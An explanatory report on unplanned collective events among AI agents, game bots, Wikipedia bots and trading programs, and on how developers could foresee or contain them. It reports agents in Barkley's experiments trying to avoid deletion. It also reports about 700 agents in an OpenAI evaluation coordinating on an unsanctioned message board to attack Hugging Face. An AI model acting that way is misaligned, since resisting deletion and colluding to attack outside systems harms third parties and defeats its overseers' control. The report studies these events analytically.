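Barkley's report does not break these results down by model or give the number of runs. The survival attempts are also hard to judge without the agents' instructions. In the first experiment, every agent's prompt gave it the ultimate goal "to live, explore, thrive" and included a warning in capital letters that it would die without energy. If the second experiment used similar wording, an agent that tried to avoid deletion was roughly following its instructions.

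### Hundreds of agents in a controlled dilemma

Willis and colleagues (2026) studied hundreds of agents at once in social dilemmas, situations where each agent gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. They asked language models to write strategies as code, then had large populations of these strategies play against one another. The coded strategies take little computing power to run, and researchers can read them before using them. This setup resembles SpaceMolt's large fleets, in which a model often writes the script but does not choose each move.

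Cooperation becomes harder in larger groups because each player gets back a smaller share of what they contribute. Suppose each player can pay one credit into a common fund, which the game triples and divides equally among all players. With two players, a contributor gets back 1.5 credits from their own payment, so even a selfish player would pay. With 300 players, a contributor gets back a hundredth of a credit. Everyone would still triple their money if all 300 paid, but each player would end up with more by keeping their credit while the others paid.

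Willis and colleagues found that, when asked for strategies that put individual gain first, newer models tended to produce worse results for the group than older ones. In their simulations of users who switch to whichever strategies earn the most, populations often settled into poor outcomes, especially when they were large and cooperation brought smaller benefits.

This gives some reason to doubt that SpaceMolt's rescuers show a general tendency to cooperate. Throwing a few fuel cells overboard is a small sacrifice, and the rescuers' owners may never have told them to put profit first. The two results are compatible if language models help by default but write ruthless strategies when asked. In that case, the owner's instructions would matter at least as much as the number of agents.

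### Telling agents from their owners

Ning Li's 2026 study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a way to detect owners' influence from the timing of posts. Many Moltbook agents used OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check the site and perhaps post. An owner who tells the agent to post immediately interrupts this pattern.

Li measured posting rhythm with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of zero. If the gaps are 1, 7, 0.5 and 7.5 hours, the average is still four hours, but the coefficient is about 0.8. Li concluded that people were behind most of the stories that had made Moltbook famous, such as agents founding religions or declaring hostility to humans.

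The method detects when an owner steps in, but not what the owner wrote in the agent's instructions beforehand. An agent told to preach a religion every four hours would look autonomous.

That would be a bigger problem in SpaceMolt, where the ten-second tick and the owners' loops make almost everyone's actions regular. Brocktree's miners would probably pass Li's test easily, but Brocktree told the developers, "Everything is decided by me." When they asked whether his AI had ever done something clever that he hadn't planned, he said, "No. Never." Another owner, hiver, controls his agents by limiting what they can find out. After one of them destroyed a new cargo ship, he hid the self-destruct command so that the agent could not discover it.

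The developers also have their own agents. One developer builds what SpaceMolt calls some of the most interesting AI characters in the galaxy. Another told a Claude model to build and run the fleet of 154 ships, which reached eighth place on the wealth rankings and gave away 500,000 credits at a party. Readers of the developers' posts can't always tell whether a player or a developer made a remarkable agent.

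A useful test for SpaceMolt would first group accounts by owner, so that a hundred ships running one script count as one decision. Owners would also have to share their logs, because the server records commands but not the prompts behind them. The logs would show which actions came from a script, which came from a model's reply, and when the owner last changed the instructions. For example, spending 90 million credits on warship licences was a person's decision if Ironlight's owner typed an order to rearm an hour after the attack, but the agent's own if the model chose the licences itself and the last human message was a week old.

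Li's rhythm test could still work for forum posts, which are much less frequent than game commands and don't depend on the game's tick. It would be worth trying on the Cult of the Signal, since its members mostly wrote.

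## Can developers foresee or contain such events?

Developers can foresee some of these events, especially those that a player or agent can set off alone. Events that need a crowd, several machines or weeks of play are much harder to find before release, so developers mostly have to contain them afterwards.

### Why testing combinations is so hard

SpaceMolt's developers admit that players find trade routes and combinations of equipment "that we never tested together". The game has 220 modules that players can fit to their ships, which makes 24,090 possible pairs and 1,750,540 possible groups of three. If one tester worked 40 hours a week and spent a minute on each combination, the pairs would take about ten weeks and the groups of three about 14 years. These figures leave out the game's nearly 500 items, 462 crafting recipes and 140 skills. The results would also be out of date almost at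 once, since the developers were releasing more than sixteen versions of the server a day.

Telephone engineers call this the feature interaction problem. A feature is an addition to a basic service, such as call forwarding, and two features interact when one changes what the other does. Features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches (Zave, 1999, *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*). *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) notes that developers usually build and test each feature in isolation. Its simplest example is a customer who has both call waiting and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy. A second call that arrives during a conversation can either wait or go to another number, so one of the features must fail.

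Other cases involve several people. Alice's phone blocks calls to Carol, but when Alice calls Bob, his phone forwards the call to Carol. Each feature works correctly on its own phone, so a tester who examined one customer at a time would find nothing wrong. Calder and colleagues conclude that there are too many combinations for manual inspection or simple testing to handle.

Testing every pair would still take far fewer than 24,090 tests, because one test can cover many pairs. A ship with ten modules covers 45, so 536 ships could in theory cover them all, although some overlap is likely in practice. This would be a good way to find two modules that crash the game or make a ship far too strong, but those 536 ships would cover less than 4% of the groups of three.

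The pair count also leaves out interactions between two copies of the same feature. Zave describes Call ASAP, which waits until two phones are free and then connects them. If Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other, both attempts can fail because each finds the other's phone busy. Both try again a short time later and fail again, although the phones are free in between.

Testers can try the combination of features that causes such an event and still miss the problem if they test it in the wrong place. Someone at Blizzard could have let a pet catch Corrupted Blood, dismissed the pet, summoned it again inside the dungeon, and seen nothing unusual.

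Calder and colleagues report that many engineers first discard the combinations that are unlikely to interact, then study the rest more closely. If SpaceMolt's modules fell into ten groups of 22, and only modules in the same group could affect one another, 2,310 pairs would remain. But this filtering could discard a pair that causes a problem. Few people would have guessed that a railgun in Elite Dangerous could go wrong because control of its owner passed from one player's machine to another.

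### What a trial run leaves out

A trial with a few hundred people can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in every 100,000 hours of play, 250 testers who play for 40 hours each have, together, about a 10% chance of seeing it. If 100,000 people then play for three hours on opening night, they will encounter it about three times, and one escape is enough for a contagious spell to spread. A fault that starts only above a certain number of players may not appear in the trial at all.

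Testers also spend their time differently from the public. In the thread *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*, Elite Dangerous players tried to work out why nobody had reported the hybrid weapons during the beta test. One had played mostly in solo mode or a private group, and had tested missions rather than looking for fights. Another had concentrated on the new engineers and didn't think fighting NPCs was a priority. The first player suggested making testers spend part of the beta in the mode that everyone shares. These are only two people's experiences, and someone else suspected that the bug was introduced at the last minute, in which case no beta test could have caught it.

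Some faults also take a long time to develop. If players in the invented wool example had stored only 10% of what they collected, the bank would have lasted 50 hours, and testers who played for one evening would have seen a healthy flock.

### Predicting an economy by simulation

Developers can also simulate a game with imaginary players before release, but the results depend on what the programmer assumes about those players. With the wool bank, the share that players store matters most:

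| Share of wool stored | Time until the bank is empty |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never |
| 10% | 50 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 5 hours 33 minutes |

Any share above zero eventually empties the bank, so a designer could have seen the danger without knowing the exact figure. But someone had to think of varying the share, and Koster writes that the team did not foresee the problem.

Language models can also supply the players' behaviour in a simulation. In *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started with one week of records from 16,294 players of a game by the Chinese company NetEase. They sorted the players into five types by how much time and money they spent, and had GPT-4 write a description of each type. Agents based on GPT-3.5 then played these roles in a simplified economy, where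 they could gather materials, improve their characters, buy tokens with real money, bid in an auction or bargain with one another in private messages.

The researchers first compared their agent with agents that acted at random, followed fixed rules, learned from rewards, or used a language model in a simpler way. Their agent was the best at building up its character, scoring 121 when resources were plentiful, compared with 92.4 for the next best. This shows that it understood the game, but not that it played as a typical player would. GPT-4 also rated how well the agents' choices fitted their descriptions, and gave average scores of 3.75 to 3.89 out of 5.

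To simulate the economy as a whole, Xu and colleagues ran 30 agents for 200 steps. In line with basic economics, auction prices tended to rise when demand exceeded supply, with a correlation of 0.67 between price and the gap between the two. The researchers did not compare the simulated prices with those in the real game, so the study shows that such agents can produce a believable market, but not that they could have predicted what a real one would do after a patch.

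### Agents as playtesters

Automated playtesting has better evidence, because researchers can count the bugs that agents find. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a test agent has to both reach the situation where something goes wrong and recognise the fault. An agent rewarded only for winning may follow the same safe route every time. The survey describes Wuji, a system that trains agents both to make progress and to explore. It found three new bugs in tests that included two commercial combat games. At Electronic Arts, agents rewarded for trying new actions reached more of a complex game world than earlier methods had. For Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space, the company used trained agents for difficult navigation but kept scripted bots for other tasks.

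Language-model agents don't need special training for each game. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried their system, TITAN, on 20 quests in two commercial online games, and it completed 95% of them. In one of the games, TITAN found nine bugs while professional testers found two, although the testers finished every quest. This is probably because TITAN reached about 72% of the possible situations in that game's quests, while the testers tended to go straight to the goal and reached only 27%.

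One bug TITAN found was in a quest that required players to kill six enemies but sometimes ended after five. Wang and colleagues think the agent found it because it would interrupt a fight to do something else. About 30% of TITAN's alarms were false. Eight teams have since used TITAN to test real games.

More recent models make fewer false reports. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) of the game company Riot Games planted one bug in each of 48 quests or groups of quests in an unpublished role-playing game. The agents could not see the game's code. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the 48 bugs. The researchers' checks found no false reports from Astra, which also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted. Some of the planted bugs appeared only when two quests overlapped, so the test included interactions between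 features.

Maniar and Banatt can also turn a successful playthrough into a script that finishes the game in less than eight minutes without using a language model. A studio could run such scripts after every patch to check that old quests still work. That would help a game like SpaceMolt, which changes many times a day, but a script that repeats a known route is unlikely to reveal a new kind of event.

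These tests would probably miss most unplanned collective events. Maniar and Banatt's game has only one player, and TITAN ignores information about other players unless the test directly concerns them. An agent that caught Corrupted Blood might also conclude that the spell was working as intended. To find an epidemic, a studio would have to run many agents on one server and track statistics across the game world, such as deaths per hour in each city.

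Such a trial may now be affordable. With a fairly cheap model, a full playthrough of the Riot researchers' game cost a median of $0.69. At that price, a session with 1,000 agents would cost about $700, though agents in a crowded world would probably have more to read and so cost more.

### Would simulated players have made the same trouble?

Many past failures depended on players' motives, such as raising their tailoring skill, playing a prank with an infected pet or getting gold to sell. A simulated player without such motives may never trigger similar failures.

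None of the five player types in Xu and colleagues' study is a cheat or a vandal, although their data recorded whether the game had caught a player cheating. Sorting players into a few average types tends to hide rare behaviour, and so does simulating only a few players. If 1% of players are pranksters and a simulation picks 30 at random, about three runs in four will contain none.

Telling a language model to act like a certain kind of person may not solve the problem. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated twelve real studies of where people first click on a screen. The models often clicked in misleading places and gave misleading reasons, and personas had only superficial effects. Games are a different setting, and Maniar and Banatt got very different playthroughs when they told one agent to seek heroic conquest and another to avoid conflict, but they do not claim that their agents faithfully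 imitate people.

A test agent arguably does not need a prankster's motives to discover what a prankster could do. Developers can give it the goal of carrying a harmful spell out of a dungeon, or of keeping as much wool as possible. Agents can also find loopholes while pursuing ordinary goals. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to ride on boxes because it helped them win, and according to the survey, agents at Electronic Arts found exploits in shooting games.

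This reply is convincing about what can happen in a game, but much less so about how often it will. An agent could show that a pet can carry Corrupted Blood into a city, but not whether five players or five thousand would try it, or whether healers would rush in and keep the outbreak going. Somebody also has to think of a suitable goal for the agent, and only someone who already suspected that hoarding mattered would have thought of keeping wool.

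### How the remedies compare

Once an event has begun, developers can slow it, block it, switch off part of the game or undo the damage. Each remedy addresses a different cause.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Cost | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit or population cap | Growth that is too fast for people to stop | Honest players have to wait, or find an area full | The ability to copy or spread |
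| Check on a total that should stay constant | Errors that create or destroy goods | Developers must record every legitimate gain and loss | Goods that exist but are out of use |
| Barrier between areas | Effects that travel | Players can move or carry things less freely | Trouble that stays within one area |
| Switching off a feature | A faulty rule, for as long as it is off | Everyone loses the feature | Damage already done |
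| Resetting the world | Accumulated damage | Players lose recent progress | The rules that caused the damage |

Rate limits mainly give people time to act. A self-copying object that doubles every minute reaches more than 1,000 copies in ten minutes. If a limit slows the doubling to once every ten minutes, there are only 64 copies after an hour. A population cap does less to preserve normal play, as Second Life's full regions showed.

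To check a total, the server adds up all the gold or wool in the world and compares it with

previous total + amount created − amount destroyed

If the actual total differs from the expected total, something has created or destroyed goods without permission. This test would be good for detecting counterfeit gold, but it would not have saved Ultima Online's sheep, because the wool in the bank, on the animals and in players' houses always added up to the correct total. An alarm on the bank alone would have been more useful. In the invented example with 90% storage, an alarm set to go off when the bank fell to 200 of its original 1,000 units would have given about an hour's warning before the bank was empty.

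A barrier works only if it covers every exit. World of Warcraft had one around Hakkar's dungeon, but stored pets got past it. Developers can try to guard each exit, which means listing them all and updating the list whenever a patch adds another. Alternatively, the game can check every character and pet that appears in a city, however it got there. This would also catch those that came through an exit the developers didn't know about, but it uses more computing power, and a strict check would remove harmless spells that players wanted to keep.

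Switching off a feature is often the quickest response if developers can do it without a new patch. Frontier did this when it took modified weapons away from Elite Dangerous's NPCs, although a moderator passed on reports that players were still encountering some of the weapons' special effects. Switching off a feature is most disruptive when other parts of the game depend on it, as Ultima Online's ecology depended on animals that stayed active when no player was nearby.

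The most drastic remedy is to restore the game world from a saved copy, which erases the progress players have made since the copy was saved. If 100,000 players each lose two hours of progress, they lose 200,000 hours in total. The copy must also come from before the trouble started, or it may contain the same infected pets or counterfeit gold, and the event can start again.

None of these remedies changes what players want. Only changing the underlying rule can fix the problem permanently, and even then players may move on to the next loophole, as the owner of SpaceMolt's Kurarin fleet did.

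### Predictability or surprise?

Developers could prevent many unplanned events by allowing fewer parts of a game to affect one another, but some designers think this would make games worse. In *Scripting Versus Emergence*, Sweetser and Wiles (2005) compare two ways to let a gun break a window. In a scripted design, developers list everything the gun can break. In an emergent design, they give bullets general properties, such as heat or force, and write rules for how glass reacts to those properties.

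Scripting gives designers full control over the story and, according to Sweetser and Wiles, avoids nasty surprises. But designers have to plan each interaction separately, and players are annoyed when one window breaks and the next one doesn't. General rules make a world more consistent and easier to extend, but with 20 kinds of weapon and 50 kinds of object, a few rules can produce 1,000 combinations that nobody has considered individually. Sweetser and Wiles warn that the resulting events can be too numerous or too subtle for testers to catch.

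Warren Spector, who led the design of Deus Ex, argues in Game Developer's *Spector go emergent game design is not all about you* that designers who can predict a player's whole experience may want to rethink their game. He says their job is to "bound the player experience", not to determine it. SpaceMolt's developers write that "prescription kills emergence". When inflation in the game's component market swung by 231 points in six hours, they noticed but were not concerned. But they removed a feature that required players to find new star systems by exploring, because they wanted the game to be more stable.

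Other designers doubt that surprise is always better. The blog post *Emergent gameplay vs whatever the other kind is* (2013) objects to speakers at a design event who seemed to treat scripted games as inherently inferior. When a reader asked Koster why nobody had copied Ultima Online's ecology, he listed inertia, complexity, a failure to see the benefits, and players' desire for predictability. Another reader pointed out that such a system is hard to balance, because hungry dragons that leave their caves too easily attack villages all the time, while players miss the point of the ecology if the dragons almost never leave. He or she added that scripting a random attack would probably be easier. A third reader replied that he was a player too and did not want predictability.

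The case for accepting failures is stronger in a single-player game. A player who climbs out of the map in Deus Ex spoils at most their own game and can load an earlier save. In a persistent world, one player's entertaining discovery can kill the characters of hundreds of other players who did not choose the risk, though they may enjoy the story years later.

Sweetser and Wiles recommend a compromise in which designers fix the boundaries, such as the story and the goals, and let players and rules interact freely inside them. This is probably the most sensible approach for a shared world, though a single gap in a boundary can start an epidemic. A team with little time for testing should therefore spend much of it on the boundaries, for example by telling agents to carry everything they can across them.

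## What do the game cases show about automated systems elsewhere?

The causes of the game events also operate outside games. Automated programs have undone one another's work on Wikipedia, driven up the price of a textbook on Amazon and deepened a stock market crash. These cases are famous because they are striking, so they can't be used to estimate how often such events happen.

### Wikipedia's editing bots

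Volunteers run bots on Wikipedia to repair links, remove vandalism and update notices. Sometimes one bot reverts another, undoing its edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, counted such reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over those ten years, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted one another about 3 times each. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese one.

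Much of this gap exists because bots edit far more than people do. Reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and the difference between the German and Portuguese bots disappears after adjusting for how much they edit. Even so, Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots interact as unpredictably and inefficiently as people, and that some of their "fights" last for years. They thought this was probably because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

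Geiger and Halfaker (2017) replied in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* that most of these reverts were not fights. In one example, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of an article on relations between Japan and the United States. A bot called Xqbot then updated an old page that redirected readers to the article. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. Both bots were running the same code to clean up after people who had renamed the article, although in the data this looks like one bot attacking another.

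The largest apparent fight between bots was also routine. In March 2013, Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots from the English Wikipedia in 20 days. These contributions were links between language editions, which a new central database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's committee for bots had approved their removal in advance.

Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another in seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016. About 562,000 of these were in articles, and in 94% of those the reverted bot never responded on the same page. They sorted the reverts by the short explanations that bots leave with their edits, checked samples by hand, and estimated that at most 4% were real conflicts, and more probably about 0.5%.

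This seems to contradict the finding of Tsvetkova and colleagues that bots return each other's reverts more evenly than people do, but Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time, while Geiger and Halfaker looked for replies on a single page. If Xqbot undoes DarknessBot's work on one page and DarknessBot undoes Xqbot's on another, the pair appears to be trading reverts evenly, although neither page contains a reply.

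Geiger and Halfaker, who wrote the reply, are both long-standing Wikipedia contributors and have worked for the foundation that supports it, so they may be inclined to defend its bots. But they published their data and code, and anyone can check their examples in the pages' histories. Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement involved links between languages, which largely matches the maintenance work that Geiger and Halfaker describe.

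A few fights were real. Mathbot updated lists of mathematicians every day and wrote each link in a long form. FrescoBot shortened these links every month or two, and Mathbot then restored the long form. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, although each bot worked as written and their developers had no fundamental disagreement. Like the guards' brawl, this fight came from an interaction between rules, but it was very slow and did little harm. Another fight came from a bug that made CyberBot II damage references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT fixed them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages.

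### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a member of Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

The two sellers of new copies were using programs to set their prices. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath set its price at 99.83% of bordeebook's, and bordeebook set its price at about 127% of profnath's. Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath slightly undercut its only competitor. Bordeebook may not have owned a copy, in which case it could charge more and buy profnath's if someone placed an order.

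If either seller had kept a fixed price, the other's price would have been fixed too. With both rules running, each full round of updates multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, eleven rounds turn $1.73 million into about $23.7 million. Eisen watched the price rise every day until it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. According to his account, quoted in Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, someone at profnath then noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program automatically reset its own to $134.97. If both sellers had then returned to their old rules, profnath's copy would have cost more than $1.7 million again after 41 rounds.

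Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the price rise with a calculator, so it was not weakly emergent. But each seller presumably knew only its own rule. Eisen points out that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices. An upper limit would have stopped the rise even if neither seller knew the other's rule. The rise was also hardly a collective event, since it involved only two programs and one book.

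### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the US futures and share regulators, the CFTC and SEC, wrote the official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It says that a large investment fund began at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of large US companies. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

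Linking sales to trading volume is usually a sensible precaution because a busy market can absorb more, but volume also includes contracts that traders pass back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's figures for high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Volume was therefore high even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought.

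A simplified calculation shows how this could speed up the fund's program. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells leads to m trades as it passes from one fast trader to another. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it sells this many in the next:

0.09 × (10,000 + m × S)

If m is 5, sales start at 900 a minute and level off at about 1,640. If m is 20, they rise from 900 to 2,520, then 5,436, then 10,685. Sales keep growing if m is above about 11, as an epidemic does when its R0 is above one. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, an average of 2,700 a minute, so it accelerated much less than in the example where m is 20.

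The futures price fell 5.1% in those 13 minutes. By the time an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The price then steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes, but some individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

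Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records that identified the account behind every futures trade. They found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders took the last contracts available at a good price before slower traders could reach them. Each firm had a reason to sell before the price fell further, and the price fell faster when many sold at once. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and that bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled the markets.

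According to the official account, the crash meets all three conditions for an unplanned collective event. Like the growth of gold farming, it came from many separate decisions that each made sense. The main difference is that gold farming grows more slowly, because owners need days or weeks to set up more bots, which gives a developer time to respond.

### Agents that organise themselves

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined an incident in an OpenAI evaluation. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents divided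 up the work and formed a hierarchy.

Among the scripted agents, a World of Warcraft pet passed on a disease by standing near people, and the programs on Amazon responded only to a number. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, exchanged information and gave one another tasks. No person planned their attack, so it meets the test for an unplanned event, but the agents themselves did a great deal of planning.

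Joint planning makes such events harder to stop. Changing either pricing rule would have ended the price rise on Amazon, and neither program would have looked for another way to raise the price. Agents that plan together may well look for another route when someone blocks the first. The evidence about their reasons is also better than for SpaceMolt, where owners' instructions are hidden. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and Greenblatt (2026) describes key events from the agents' transcripts and messages.

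### Do the game cases fit a theory of multi-agent risk?

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide failures among AI agents into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. In one demonstration, researchers trained one language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

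Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Examples include wars, lawsuits and fishing a lake until it is empty. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. For example, after German petrol stations adopted pricing programs, profit margins rose by 28% in places with two competitors.

| Game case | Kind of failure | Why |
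|---|---|---|
| Apple pickers that shot at each other | Conflict | Both would often have done better if neither had attacked |
| Gold-farming bots | Conflict | Each owner added bots, which reduced the profits of all |
| Ultima Online's missing sheep | Conflict, but among players | Each player kept wool that everyone needed back in circulation |
| SpaceMolt miners that flew to help one another and died | Roughly miscoordination | They had one owner and one goal, but their joint response failed |
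| The suspected "cartel" of RuneScape bots | Collusion, if it exists | One owner's script could explain the same behaviour |
| Seekers that rode on boxes | None | The designers wanted the teams to compete |
| Corrupted Blood | None | Pets and guards had no goal that involved the disease |
| Elite Dangerous's hybrid guns | None | A pointer led to the wrong data |

The three kinds of failure fit well when agents pursue goals, but several of the best-known game events happened because agents carried something or contained an error. Hammond and colleagues partly allow for this by discussing failures that come from incompetence or vulnerability separately, under seven "risk factors". One is network effects, where a small change spreads through many connected agents. This describes Corrupted Blood fairly well. Another is selection pressure, under which they cite OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. They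 list the flash crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics (feedback between systems that react to one another), and do not assign it to any of the three kinds.

The hybrid guns fall outside the framework because Hammond and colleagues exclude problems that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system, and the pointer error is such a problem.

The attack on Hugging Face fits Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion, which is broad enough to include agents that share a goal their makers would reject. No game case provides good evidence of collusion, probably because most agents in games could not communicate or had a single owner who wanted them to cooperate. Someone who listed dangers from the game cases alone would therefore have had little warning of the Hugging Face attack, the most serious case here.

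### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) argues in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will inevitably have accidents because of how they are built. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes his definitions of two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other outside the normal sequence of work. The other is tight coupling, where there is "no slack or buffer" between parts, so trouble in one quickly reaches the next.

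According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow distinguishes system accidents from simple breakdowns by whether the designers anticipated how the failures would interact. A system accident is "normal" in the sense that it will eventually happen, even if it is rare.

The flash crash had both properties. Corrupted Blood did too, because a rule for storing pets affected a contagious spell in an unexpected way and the infection spread in seconds. The conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot was much more loosely coupled. Weeks passed between clashes and anyone could undo the damage, so the bots' opposing rules ran for two and a half years without a crisis. Ultima Online's wool bank fits this pattern poorly, since it was a simple stock that ran down.

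Perrow's theory also differs from the game cases in that it is mainly about parts that fail. In a pure rule interaction, every part does exactly what its designer intended, so a backup does not help.

The main criticism of Perrow is that he is too pessimistic. A rival school, high-reliability theory, studies organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Perrow concedes that better organisation and technology made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. The five-second pause during the flash crash shows that even a little slack can help. His claim is also hard to test, because the accidents it predicts are supposed to be rare, so a long record without one does not disprove it.

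The games give some support to both sides. Corrupted Blood, for example, escaped again years after Blizzard had closed its original route. Perrow also warns that safeguards can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complicated, as at Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Lineage's duty on heavy traders, which led them to form chains, was a much milder case. But most of the fixes in the games at least reduced the original problem, which suggests that particular kinds of accident can often be prevented even if some accident remains likely.

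### Where the comparison fails

A game company can restore its world from a saved copy or delete whatever has gone wrong. Wikipedia can also restore earlier versions of its pages. Restoring an earlier state is much harder when other people have already acted on the result, for example by selling shares because the price was falling. Developers who can undo a mistake have less reason to prevent it, so unplanned events are probably more common in games than in systems where mistakes are permanent.

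Harm in games also has minor consequences, which makes games doubtful models of epidemics and affects how much companies spend on safety. A studio might reasonably release an update with a small chance of emptying its game's cities for a week, but a hospital could not accept the same chance of losing its patients' records. The mechanism behind a failure in a game can therefore also operate in other systems, though the probability of failure may be different there.

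Someone at a game company can also read all the rules. Mark Allen could trace Elite Dangerous's superweapons to a single pointer because Frontier owned the code for both the guns and the pilots. In a market, each firm keeps its programs secret, and regulators needed almost five months to publish their account of a crash that lasted minutes. Even the makers of learned and language-model agents cannot work out how they will behave by reading the code, the way Ultima Online's developers could with a wolf. Games with scripted agents therefore make unplanned events look easier to explain and repair than they are likely to be elsewhere. SpaceMolt is a closer comparison, since its developers know the rules of the world but not the instructions given to the agents in it.

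Many players enjoy disorder, too, as the Corrupted Blood outbreak showed. Few people want their bank or power grid to fail, so systems outside games should have fewer pranksters. But those systems can attract people with stronger motives, such as money, who are likely to try harder and for longer. RuneScape's gold farmers are probably a better guide to their behaviour than the players who summoned infected pets in a crowded in-game bank.
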